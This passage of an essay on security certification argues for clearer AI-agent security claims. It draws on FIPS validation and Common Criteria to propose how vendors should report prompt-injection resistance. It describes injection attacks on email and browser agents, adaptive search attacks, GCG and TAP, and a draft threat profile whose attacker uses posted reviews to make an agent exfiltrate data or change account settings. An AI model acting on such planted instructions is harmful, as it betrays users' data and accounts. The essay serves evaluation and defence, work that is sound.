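Certification records what an evaluator examined, and in which version and configuration. Zorz (2026), in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, warns that it does not show whether a product is secure today. Buyers can also lose the benefit of a certificate without noticing. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, gives the example of a company that runs a validated module on an operating-system kernel or container base that the laboratory did not test. The company has left the tested configuration, even if NIST's rules allow the vendor or user to affirm that the module still works there.

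Hurst also describes applications with a copy of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, built into the program file. Updating OpenSSL on the host computer does not change that copy. A program can also contain several copies, such as one for network connections and another for encrypting storage. The customer has to ask the manufacturer which copy performs which operation, because a program can use OpenSSL without using the validated version for a given operation.

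A certificate's status can also change while the module stays the same. On September 21, 2026, all remaining certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to NIST's historical list (Ivezic, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*, 2026). The move did not revoke them, which would have ruled out any claim of compliance. NIST still supports buying and using these modules for existing systems (*FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*), though 808bits notes that agencies should no longer include them in new procurements. A vendor could therefore truthfully say "We have a FIPS certificate" on both September 20 and September 22, but the claim would mean something different to a federal buyer on each day. Vendors should give the standard and current status along with the certificate number.

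### What an agent's boundary must name

An agent's boundary has to include everything that could change how the agent responds to hostile text or how much damage it could do. The table lists eight items, with entries that an email assistant's vendor might write.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The dated model identifier, and any older model that answers in its place |
| System prompt | Version 14 of the vendor's standing instructions, which customers cannot edit |
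| Tools and permissions | Reads the inbox, searches all mail, sends to any address |
| Memory | Keeps notes from one session to the next |
| Reasoning setting | Extended reasoning on, as by default |
| Safeguards | Version 5 of the injection classifier, at its default threshold |
| Approval prompts | The user must confirm mail to a new recipient |
| Sales channel | The vendor's own web application, excluding the API and resellers |

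The system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions to the model, can affect safety by itself. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API (the developer interface) with no system prompt. A developer who calls the same model with a different prompt, or none, therefore cannot assume the same behaviour. The tests covered users who asked for harmful things, so they don't show how much a prompt helps against injection.

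The setting "safeguards on" is too vague, because vendors replace their safeguards. Anthropic tested browser agents against an adaptive attacker that was allowed 100 attempts in each environment. For Claude Opus 4.5, it reported an attack success rate of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. A vendor could have described either of the last two figures as "Opus 4.5 with safeguards", although one is more than five times the other.

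Memory matters because an attack may outlast the session it arrives in. If the email assistant saves a stranger's instruction as a note about the user's preferences, it may forward the merger file a week later, when the hostile message is no longer in its context. A test that starts every attempt with an empty memory would not detect this attack.

Approval prompts can make a test result look better than it should. Suppose the assistant tries to forward the file and the software asks the user to confirm. A tester who counts this as a blocked attack is assuming that users read the prompts and refuse the bad requests. Some users will click "yes" out of habit, especially if they see thirty prompts a day. The vendor should state what the prompt covers and how the tester responded to it.

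The sales channel belongs on the list because one model name can cover several products. Microsoft sells two versions of Claude Opus 4.8 through its Foundry service. Version 1 runs on Anthropic's infrastructure and includes code execution and a files interface. Version 2 runs on Microsoft's infrastructure and had neither feature when Microsoft wrote its description. A rate measured on an agent that can execute code may not hold for one that cannot, even though both are sold as Opus 4.8.

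### Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser

Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8 shows how much these details can change a claim. Professional red-teamers developed attacks for 129 web environments, and Anthropic ran ten attempts in each. With extended reasoning on, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. At least one attempt succeeded in 62.8% of environments without safeguards and in 3.9% (five of the 129) with them.

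Both rates include only the injections that the model viewed, since models take different routes through a website and may never open the page containing the attack. Anthropic also cautions that the attacks may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8 because the red-teamers developed them against Opus 4.7. The 0.5% could therefore understate the risk from an attacker who studies the newer model.

The safeguards were probes, small detectors that Anthropic trained on the model's internal representations. Anthropic says it applies them by default to "most of our agentic products", and it designed the browser test for products such as the Claude in Chrome extension and Claude Cowork. VentureBeat reported that the API supplies the model without the probes and advised buyers to confirm in writing which figure applies to their integration. A firm that built its own browsing agent on the plain API and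 quoted 0.5% would be claiming protection it did not have. The 31.5% figure is a better starting estimate, though the firm's own prompt and tools could make its true rate higher or lower.

Nor can a buyer take the effect of the safeguards in the browser and assume it elsewhere. These are the single-attempt rates for Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning on:

| Surface | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Reduction |
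|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 31.5% | 0.5% | 63-fold |
| Coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 3.4-fold |
| Computer use | 7.14% | 5.11% | 1.4-fold |

In computer use, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in seven of the 14 test cases without the safeguards and eight with them, which is not a significant difference. A buyer who had read only the browser result might have expected the same product line to resist almost all attacks on the desktop.

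The effect of the reasoning setting is just as hard to predict. Turning reasoning off lowered the attack success rate from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser without safeguards, but raised it from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding. Buyers therefore have no general rule for converting a figure from one setting to the other, so the vendor has to test and report the setting that customers will use.

Measured against the eight items, Anthropic's browser table does well on three. It gives the model, the reasoning setting and whether safeguards were on. The accompanying text omits the system prompt, the version of the probes, the agent's permissions and whether a user had to approve any actions. A claim that a buyer could check would start from a description like this one, in which the bracketed parts are for Anthropic to fill in:

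> This claim covers Claude Opus 4.8 in the Claude in Chrome extension, version [number], with extended reasoning and probes [version] turned on, default permissions, and [approval setting]. It does not cover the API or other companies' products.

### Right answers and moving targets

Given a key and a block of data, the AES cipher has exactly one correct output, so a laboratory can compare a module's output with it and treat any mismatch as an error. An agent that summarises the morning's mail has no single correct output, because thousands of different summaries would be acceptable. A tester can check whether the agent forwarded the merger file, but only for the attacks that somebody thought to try. A laboratory can therefore certify that a module implements AES correctly, but for an agent's resistance to injection it could report only a rate against named attacks.

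A narrow boundary also works for FIPS because a module does a well-defined job for whatever application calls it, so the standard doesn't have to cover the application. With an agent, however, the application determines which strangers can reach the model and what the model can do for them. A certificate for the model alone would omit much of what determines whether the merger file leaks.

The third difference is that many agents are hosted services. A customer can keep a validated software module as a file and verify that it has not changed. The vendor of a hosted assistant can rewrite the system prompt or retrain a classifier overnight, and the customer may not notice. Named models also change quickly. Anthropic published the Opus 4.8 card on May 28, 2026, and released Opus 5 in July. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 scored 2.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark at 15 attempts, compared with 5.5%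 for Opus 4.8, so the older model's figure was out of date within about two months. A FIPS validation begun the day the Opus 4.8 card came out might well still be in progress.

### When validation lags behind patches

The wait for FIPS validation has become shorter but remains long by the standards of AI companies. NIST's *Modules In Process List* contained 181 modules on November 30, 2026. It had contained 236 on September 24, 2025, according to a conference presentation by Lawlor (2025). Of the 13 modules publicly listed as waiting for a reviewer, eight had reached that stage in November and one in late October. The other four, all from the memory-chip maker SK hynix, had been at that stage since 2025. A laboratory must pay NIST's fee before review can start, so those four may not be waiting for NIST.

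Review and the exchange of comments then take months. The oldest entry under review dated from July 30. SafeLogic, which sells encryption modules, submitted one on May 19 and hoped to have it validated before the end of the year, according to Archer (2026) in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*. On November 30, more than six months after submission, SafeLogic was still resolving comments. Modules that finished earlier in 2026 took longer. The certificate-tracking project sec-certs lists 377 days for an Amazon module, and its *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel module shows 341 days in the queue, 250 of them waiting for review to begin. Six months to a year looks like a reasonable guess for a new submission.

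Those figures leave out the laboratory's work beforehand. OpenSSL 3.5, which includes algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, was released in April 2025 and received its certificate about 19 months later. By December 2026, Hurst had found only 23 records for the main new algorithms among 854 FIPS 140-3 module records. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that a full validation takes 18 to 30 months and costs $200,000 or more. However, its estimate of a nearly two-year wait before review begins no longer matches NIST's list.

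Delay becomes a security problem when a vendor has to fix a flaw. The fix creates a new version, but the certificate names the old one. Until the programme accepts the update, a customer who must use validated cryptography may have to choose between certified software with a known flaw and repaired software that isn't certified. Validation can even introduce a flaw. 808bits cites a YubiKey, a small hardware key for logging in, whose certified model was weaker than the consumer model because of the self-tests FIPS requires.

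Dropping validation would have drawbacks too. NIST's *CMVP handout* (2011) reported that 61% of the modules brought for testing had security flaws, which vendors corrected during validation. The figure is old and comes from the body that runs the programme, but it suggests that many vendors did not know about the flaws in their products until a laboratory tested them.

In 2024, NIST tried to speed up validation by issuing interim certificates after a lighter review. These certificates are valid for two years instead of five. *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, by the testing laboratory atsec, described the queue as "much improved" that year, but Lawlor judged in 2025 that the measure had not significantly shortened the wait.

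For agents, a rule that buyers may run only the validated version would do more harm than it does for encryption. When OpenAI found a new class of attacks on its Atlas browser agent, it shipped an update. A customer who had to wait a year for the update to be certified would have spent that year exposed to attacks that the vendor already knew how to reduce. It would be better for the vendor to release the fix at once, rerun the same tests on the new version and publish the result under the new version number, with a rule for when the old figure expires. An outside laboratory could repeat the tests less often. The vendor's statement would then name both the version customers are running and the last version an outsider tested, so buyers could see how far apart they were.

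## Stating the attacker and the assumptions: lessons from Common Criteria

A security claim has to specify the attacker as well as the product. The most developed rules for this come from Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as operating systems, network devices and chips. FIPS validation tests every cryptographic module against one fixed standard, whereas Common Criteria lets vendors and groups of buyers choose which threats a product is evaluated against. This flexibility suits AI agents, whose risks vary widely by use. But it also allowed Microsoft to promote a Windows 2000 certificate whose assumptions excluded most of the attackers its customers had reason to fear.

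### The documents behind a certificate

The target of evaluation is whatever the evaluators examine, which may be a whole product, part of a product, or several products together. Common Criteria (2022) warns vendors not to present an evaluation of one part as an evaluation of the whole. For each target of evaluation, the vendor writes a document called a security target, which sets out the threats, assumptions and requirements for that product. A protection profile sets these out for a class of products, such as mobile devices, without referring to how any one of them works.

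The requirements come in two groups. Functional requirements describe what the product must do, such as identifying each user before sending that user's files. Assurance requirements describe how evaluators will check that it does, for example by reading the design documents or trying to break in. Both come from a standard catalogue, so a buyer can compare two security targets even if the vendors describe their problems in different words.

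In Common Criteria, a threat consists of a threat agent, an adverse action and an asset. One of its examples is a paid hacker with substantial expertise and standard equipment who remotely copies confidential files from a company network. For the email assistant, the threat agent is a stranger who can send the user mail, the adverse action is making the assistant forward messages, and the asset is the merger correspondence.

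Assumptions describe the product's surroundings, such as that users won't write down their passwords. Evaluators take them as true without testing them, so a vendor may never make an assumption about the product itself. The email assistant's vendor could not assume that the model ignores instructions in strangers' messages, because the evaluation should test that. It could try assuming that users receive mail only from trusted colleagues, and the assistant might then pass easily because nobody in the evaluation would be trying to attack it. The standard relies on evaluators to notice when an assumption is unrealistic for that type of product.

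Under Common Criteria, if a vendor cannot obtain the evidence needed to evaluate a third party's component, that component counts as part of the operational environment, and the security target states that it must work as intended. A company that builds an assistant on another developer's model could use this rule to keep the model out of the evaluation. A protection profile for agents would have to forbid this, because the model is the part that a stranger's text steers.

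### What an assurance level measures

Common Criteria is best known for its evaluation assurance levels (EALs). The table summarises the seven levels that Common Criteria (2022) defines and the main additions at each.

| Level | Short name | What evaluators add | Attacker to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Independent tests against the documentation, and a search for publicly known flaws | Basic |
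| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The basic design and the developer's own test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage and controls on the development site | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A more detailed design and some of the implementation | Enhanced-Basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Design descriptions in a restricted, precisely defined notation | Moderate |
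| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design | A mathematical model of selected security policies | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design | A mathematical high-level design, and a repeat of all the developer's tests | High |

An assurance level describes how thoroughly the evaluators checked a product. Buyers have to read the security target or the protection profile to learn which claims were checked. Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* gives the example of a customer who needs software that always paints the screen black. A vendor could legitimately obtain an EAL4 certificate for a program that very reliably paints the screen red, even though that program would be useless to the customer.

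The last column of the table names an attacker the product must resist, but evaluators check only whether that attacker can violate the security target's requirements while all the target's assumptions hold. A higher level also doesn't always mean a stronger attacker. From EAL2 to EAL3, and from EAL6 to EAL7, evaluators examine more evidence about resistance to the same grade of attacker.

An agent vendor could make a similar impression by advertising the number of attacks it ran without describing the attacker.

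### Windows 2000 at EAL4

In October 2002, Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4. The company promoted the certificate heavily, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). Jonathan Shapiro, an operating-system security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, published an answer to the questions he had been getting about what it meant.

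The evaluators of Windows 2000 used the Controlled Access Protection Profile (CAPP), with some additions. CAPP assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and aims to protect against inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security. It is explicitly not meant for "determined attempts by hostile and well funded attackers", and it does not fully address malicious developers or administrators. Shapiro took this to mean that customers should not connect the machine to the internet, run email on it or install software from anyone they didn't trust completely, restrictions that few buyers could have followed.

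Shapiro also criticized the evaluation level, arguing that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all and amounts to an audit of paperwork. This is wrong for at least the 2022 edition, in which EAL4 evaluators study part of the implementation and try to break in. His criticism of the profile is much stronger, because evaluation at a higher level would only have given buyers more confidence that Windows met a weak set of requirements.

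Jim Hughes (2002) agreed with most of Shapiro's article, but pointed out on a cryptography mailing list that CAPP describes itself as suitable for environments with a "moderate level of risk to the assets", which seemed inconsistent with Shapiro's reading. Shapiro (2002) answered in *Windows 2000 declared secure* that the word "moderate" was unfortunate. He wrote that the Common Criteria community feared people would think assurance impossibly difficult, so its descriptions of the levels had suffered a kind of grade inflation.

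In *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jarvis (2004) replied that people misunderstand, and often overstate, what Common Criteria and an EAL show about a product's security. Jarvis added that protection profiles were optional and had not caught on as their designers probably expected, partly because writing them took independent groups so much time and effort. Shapiro had conceded that CAPP was the most complete standardised profile for operating systems, so Microsoft may have had nothing better to choose. Shapiro also thought that commercial Unix-like systems such as Linux did no better than Windows on the requirements, though they were harder to penetrate.

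These replies fairly defend the evaluators, who did what the profile required and made no claim about determined attackers. But they do little to defend the advertising, because "EAL4" appeared in the announcement while the most important exclusion was on page 9 of a separate document.

The episode also shows that assuming a weak attacker can make a claim nearly impossible to refute. In a comment posted on December 12, 2002 in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 rating*, construx (2002) noted that Microsoft had already issued two "critical" security bulletins and one "important" one that month, and argued that people should judge an operating system mainly by its real-world performance. But a break-in by a determined attacker would not have contradicted the Windows certificate, because CAPP had excluded such attackers. In the same way, break-ins by determined attackers would not contradict an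 agent vendor's claim that covered only careless or casual ones.

### Why profiles make products comparable

The US scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), has moved away from assurance levels and now organises its evaluations around protection profiles. *US NIAP Overview* (Rolf, 2025), by the scheme's director, describes a process that starts with a profile, a product and a draft security target. The process covered more than 250 products and 1,000 product configurations.

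The most likely reason for the change is that it makes products easier to compare. When each vendor writes its own security target, two products can both reach EAL4 despite being evaluated against different threats and under different assumptions, so buyers can learn almost nothing from the shared label about which is safer. A profile sets the threats, assumptions and requirements for the whole class of products before any vendor applies.

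The 2022 edition of the standard strengthens this with exact conformance, under which a vendor's security target must use the profile's requirements without dropping difficult ones or adding easy ones. The edition also lets a profile specify how evaluators should check each security function, which leaves less to the laboratory's judgement. Under the looser alternative, demonstrable conformance, a vendor may solve the same general problem differently if its solution is at least as restrictive.

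Exact conformance seems the better choice for agents, even though a vendor with an unusual extra protection gets no credit for it, because variety is a much bigger problem than rigidity in the report cards that AI developers now publish.

However, a common profile is not necessarily a good one. CAPP assumed a weak attacker, so buyers could compare the operating systems evaluated against it and still learn little about how secure those systems would be on the internet. Anyone writing a profile for agents would have to decide how strong the attacker should be, and Common Criteria has a method for that.

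### Scoring an attack

Common Criteria uses the term "attack potential" for the effort an attack requires. Its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) measures attack potential with five factors. Evaluators give each factor points and add them up.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; two months 7; then rising to 17 for six months and 19 for longer |
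| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

A total of 0 to 9 is Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate, and 20 to 24 is High. A total of 25 or more is beyond High.

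The evaluators list the possible attacks, score each one and, where necessary, try it. They then compare each successful attack's score with the level the vendor claimed. At EAL4, a product must resist attackers up to Enhanced-Basic, so it fails if any successful attack scores 13 or less. If the lowest-scoring successful attack scores 14, the product passes, and the flaw remains as a "residual vulnerability" that a stronger attacker could exploit.

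The methodology's worked example is a terminal that users unlock with a pass number of four to six digits. No digit may repeat, and runs such as 7654 are forbidden. If a user picks only four digits, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 without the 14 forbidden runs. An attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average. The terminal locks after a sixth failure but resets its count every five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without being locked out. At that rate, the average attack takes about 42 hours.

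That is more than a day and less than a week, which scores 1 point for time. The attacker can be a layman (0) with public knowledge (0) and standard equipment (0), and nobody controls access to the terminals (0), so the total is 1. The methodology describes this total as too low to rate, although its table would class it as Basic.

If the system required six digits, the same arithmetic would give 151,190 possibilities and an average attack of about 52 days. The score for time would rise to 7, but the attack would still be only Basic. If guards also watched the terminals, weeks of undisturbed access would be hard to get. The window of opportunity would then count as difficult, which adds 10 points and brings the total to 17, or Moderate. The guards improve the rating more than the extra digits do, but they are part of the surroundings, which the evaluators assume and never test.

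The methodology describes its point values as "not mathematically proven" and says that evaluators may need to adjust them to the technology. It is more useful for the habits it imposes on evaluators than for these values. Motivation, for instance, has no row in the table because evaluators cannot easily turn it into a probability of attack. Instead, they consider what resources a motivated attacker would be able and willing to use. This avoids the vagueness that Herley criticised in the phrase "a sufficiently motivated attacker".

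### An equivalent for prompt injection

The official table's scores for attacks on the email assistant aren't very informative. A stranger who spends an afternoon hiding text in a message might score 3, for being proficient. An expert who spends two weeks with specialised attack software and needs only brief access to the target would score 2 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 13. The second attacker is far more dangerous, yet the table puts them only one grade apart. It also has no row for whether the attacker can see the assistant's responses, which an adaptive attack requires.

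Adapting the table to one kind of product has a precedent. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, has its own version of the factors, including a separate one for how many samples of the device the attacker can get. A version for prompt injection might look like this:

| Factor | Weak | Middling | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
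| Live attempts on one user | 1 | 10 | 100 or more |
| Access to the model | None before the attack | Can rehearse on the same product with an ordinary account | Has the model's weights or internal scores |
| Knowledge of the system prompt | None | A partial or outdated copy | The full current text and list of tools |
| Sight of responses | None | Learns whether the attack worked | Reads everything the agent writes |
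| Money | Under $100 | Up to $10,000 | More than $10,000 |

Live attempts need a separate row because rehearsing is much safer for the attacker than trying on the real target. The official methodology notes that some attacks take long preparation and only brief contact with the target. Anyone who can buy the email assistant can practise on a private copy for a month, choose the wording that works best and send a single message to the victim. A claim that allows "ten attempts" without mentioning rehearsal could describe either an amateur or an attacker who has practised for a month. For a product on general sale, the middle column is therefore the lowest realistic setting for access to the model.

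Money replaces expertise because attackers can now buy automated attack software that supplies much of the skill. The official methodology already notes that freely distributed tools let unskilled people carry out attacks that once needed an expert. The International Common Criteria Conference scheduled a panel for October 2026 on how AI is changing evaluation, including the calculation of attack potential. Once a working injection is published, an attack can move from the right of the money row to the left overnight, so any rating needs a date.

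A vendor should publish the setting for each factor but no total. Nobody has measured how many live attempts help an attacker as much as a copy of the system prompt, and a total would hide the difference between a well-resourced attacker with no view of the system and a poorly resourced one with a full view. Separate settings also make existing tests easier to tell apart. For example, Google's automated attacker belongs in the strong column for access because it has access to its target's probability scores.

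A product fails a Common Criteria evaluation if even one attack within the assumed attacker's means succeeds. That rule does not carry over to AI agents. Every model in the public competition that Dziemian reported on was vulnerable to some attacks, so the rule would probably fail every agent that depends on its model to resist injection, and buyers could no longer tell the better products from the worse. Tests of agents should use the attack-potential scale to define the attacker, then report how often that attacker succeeds.

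### A draft threat profile for browser agents

NIAP's profiles share a format. The *Protection Profile for Retransmission Device* (2025), for example, lists the threats first, then the assumptions, then the objectives and requirements that follow from them. The draft below covers only the threats and assumptions for agents that work in a web browser.

| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Product class | Agents that read web pages, click, type and submit forms in a browser where the user is logged in to other sites. The model and its safeguards are part of the target. |
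| Assets | Private data in the user's accounts and open tabs; money and stored payment details; control of the accounts; files the agent can open |
| Attacker | An outsider who writes content on pages the agent visits, including reviews, comments and advertisements on sites that somebody else runs |
| Attacker's goals | Send private data to an outsider; spend or move money; change a password, recovery address or sharing setting; post or send a message as the user; download and run a program |
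| Attacker's access | Ten live attempts per scenario; rehearsal on the attacker's own account, with a total budget of $1,000; no copy of the system prompt; sight only of public pages and of whatever reaches the attacker's own server |
| User assumed | Gives honest tasks, keeps the default settings, does not watch the agent work and approves every confirmation prompt |
| Surroundings assumed | The browser and operating system are up to date and free of malware; other websites enforce their own access rules |
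| Exclusions | Users who attack their own agent; people with access to the user's computer; the vendor's staff; tampering with training data; false information that misleads the agent but causes none of the actions above |

Each goal, together with the attacker and an asset, forms a threat in the Common Criteria sense. For example, an outsider posts a shopping-site review that makes the agent change the recovery address of the user's email account. The wording about reviews and advertisements matters because a profile limited to attackers with their own websites would reward a vendor for keeping a list of trusted sites, even though strangers can post on many of them.

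Vendors would probably object most to the assumption that the user approves every prompt. Under it, a product gets no credit for prompts that are clear and rare enough for people to read. The opposite assumption is worse because a product could then score perfectly by asking permission for everything. CAPP assumed a similarly generous "well-managed user community." A vendor with good prompts could also publish a rate based on a study of how real users respond.

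The ten attempts and the $1,000 are placeholders. A group writing a real profile should base these values on evidence about actual attacks. It might also define two attackers, one for agents that do ordinary browsing and a stronger one for agents that handle payments. Every vendor would then report results against both.

Buyers should read the exclusions first, because the figures don't cover the excluded risks. A news organisation that uses an agent for research may worry more about false information than about stolen money, and for that buyer this profile omits the main risk. Vendors should print the exclusions beside the headline rate, so that buyers don't have to look for them in another document.

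### What the certification schemes have begun

No certification scheme appears to have published a protection profile for AI agents by the start of December 2026. The nearest one for a browser agent may be NIAP's *Protection Profile for Application Software*, which covers web browsers and email clients. It defines the target of evaluation as the software in the application's installation package, so it might well exclude a model running on the vendor's servers.

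Work has started on a Common Criteria profile for AI in general. *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), presented at the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome, describes a modular profile for systems based on machine learning. It applies ordinary vulnerability analysis and penetration testing to the AI-specific assets defined in a draft European standard, whereas most current testing targets the model itself. Testing the whole system suits agents, but a profile for all machine learning would need an additional module to describe an attacker who writes on web pages.

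Another talk at ICCC described how vendors can certify systems with language models now, at EAL2. The vendor treats the model as an isolated component outside the security functions and places deterministic "mediator" software around it. The certificate could be valuable if the mediator blocks the harmful action whatever the model does. It would not cover how often the model follows a stranger's instructions, so a vendor that advertised it as proof of a robust model would repeat Microsoft's mistake.

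The ICCC (2026) agenda also included a French proposal for evaluating products that integrate AI, and updates from the US and German schemes. No session title mentioned a profile for agents, and the EU's scheme, EUCC, does not seem to have begun one either.

ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), published in May, is a new edition of the standard on which Common Criteria's 2022 version is based. A separate ISO project, numbered 26160, would add notes on AI to the assurance requirements and may also add a new class of functional requirements for AI. It was at the proposal stage in November 2025, and a working group has since produced a draft. If ISO adopts it, anyone writing an agent profile will have standard wording to draw on but will still have to choose the threats.

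NIST has done more on agents specifically, but this work does not produce certificates. In January 2026 it published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). *New NIST Initiative Aims to Promote Secure, Interoperable Agentic AI Systems* (Collins, 2026) reports that NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February to support industry-led protocols and security research. NIST is also writing a Cyber AI Profile, and discussed agents at its *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) in May.

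According to NIST (2026), the Cyber AI Profile will help organisations with governance, oversight, access control and monitoring. Buyers could easily mistake it for a protection profile, which sets requirements that a laboratory can test a product against. A vendor that says it follows the Cyber AI Profile is describing how it manages risk, so buyers would still have to ask which attackers its agent can resist.

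## Choosing the attacks and the benchmark

A threat model limits what the attacker may do, but the tester still has to choose which attacks to try within those limits, and that choice can decide the result. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, describes tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and a vendor that tried only existing attacks could have truthfully published that figure. The strongest of a new batch of attacks, written for that model, succeeded 81% of the time.

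### Four ways to obtain attacks

A benchmark is a fixed set of scenarios with a fixed way of scoring them. Some benchmarks include attacks, while others require testers to supply their own. Testers obtain attacks in four main ways.

| Kind of test | How it works | Cost | What a low rate shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | The tester runs a list of attacks written beforehand | One run of the agent per attack | The product resists the attacks on the list |
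| Transferred | The tester develops attacks on one model and tries them on another | Little, once the attacks exist | Attacks that beat the first model do not carry over |
| Automated adaptive | A program proposes an attack, observes the response and revises the attack | Tens to hundreds of runs per scenario | This program failed within its budget |
| Human red-teaming | People study the responses and revise their attacks by hand | Fees or prize money, and days or weeks of work | These people failed in the time they had |

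The categories overlap. The IPI benchmark in vendors' system cards is static, and it is also largely a transferred test because many of its attacks first worked on other models. According to *AutoPI* (2026), Anthropic and Google both replay a fixed set of attacks from Gray Swan's competition, which Google apparently started doing recently. *AutoPI* uses the same scenarios but with adaptive attacks.

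### When the attacker adapts

CAISI took care that its 81% did not come from attacks fitted to particular tasks. It used AgentDojo, which simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack team. CAISI's staff worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop the attacks on a random subset of the office tasks, then measured them on office tasks they had held back. The attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the target's environment.

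That example involved one model and one team. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The researchers included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

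They tested the agent defences mainly with a search program. A language model writes variations on earlier attacks, the program tries them on the target, and a second model scores each result from 1 to 10. The program keeps the promising attacks and repeats this for up to 800 queries per scenario. The table compares this search with AgentDojo's standard static attack in some of the combinations they tested. Spotlighting marks outside text with special delimiters, PIGuard is a filter, and MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist injection.

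| Model | Added defence | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | None | 5% | 96% | 37 |

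With GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, either with any of the seven added defences or with none. The search attack succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time. A buyer using only the static test could not have told which defence was best, or whether any of them was better than none.

These rates do not estimate how often attacks on customers would succeed. When the search program attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score, which a stranger emailing the assistant would not see. The researchers also gave their attackers generous computing resources because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Even so, the median successful search took fewer than 100 queries in all but one of the 32 combinations of model and defence. The researchers left out CaMeL and similar designs, against which the attacks were bound to fail in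 most of the scenarios.

The gap between static and adaptive results can also be much smaller. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a newer model, with PIGuard added. The static attack never succeeded, while the adaptive one succeeded 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% in the banking tasks. No multiplier converts a static rate into an adaptive one, so a vendor that wants to claim resistance to adaptive attackers has to test against them.

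### Weak attackers and borrowed attacks

A vendor can truthfully call a test adaptive even if the attacker was weak. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compares two automated methods. GCG, which needs access to the model's internals, alters individual tokens around the attacker's instruction. TAP uses one language model to write attacks in ordinary prose and another to score them. Tailoring an attack to one task took about 1.5 hours on a high-end graphics processor with GCG and 0.6 hours with TAP. TAP was also more effective. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, attacks meant to work across many tasks succeeded 45.2% of the time with TAP and 24.1% with GCG.

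TAP's result against GPT-5 depended heavily on which model wrote the attacks. Attacks meant for many tasks succeeded 0.4% of the time when GPT-5-mini wrote them and 4.7% when GPT-5 did, with nothing else changed. Some models also refuse to write attacks. Before Hofer and colleagues reworded the instructions and changed the scoring, 37% of the injections left at the end of GPT-5-mini's unsuccessful searches were empty. A vendor could therefore report a low success rate partly because the model it used to write attacks refused to write them.

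Results from attacks borrowed from another model are even harder to interpret. Hofer and colleagues found that GCG attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If attacks from a small open model rarely succeed against a leading model, that is therefore very weak evidence that the leading model is secure.

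Attacks that beat a strong model work on other models much more often than attacks that beat a weak one. After Gray Swan's competition, Dziemian and colleagues re-ran a selection of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. When a test reuses attacks developed against another model, the report should therefore name that model.

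### What human attackers add

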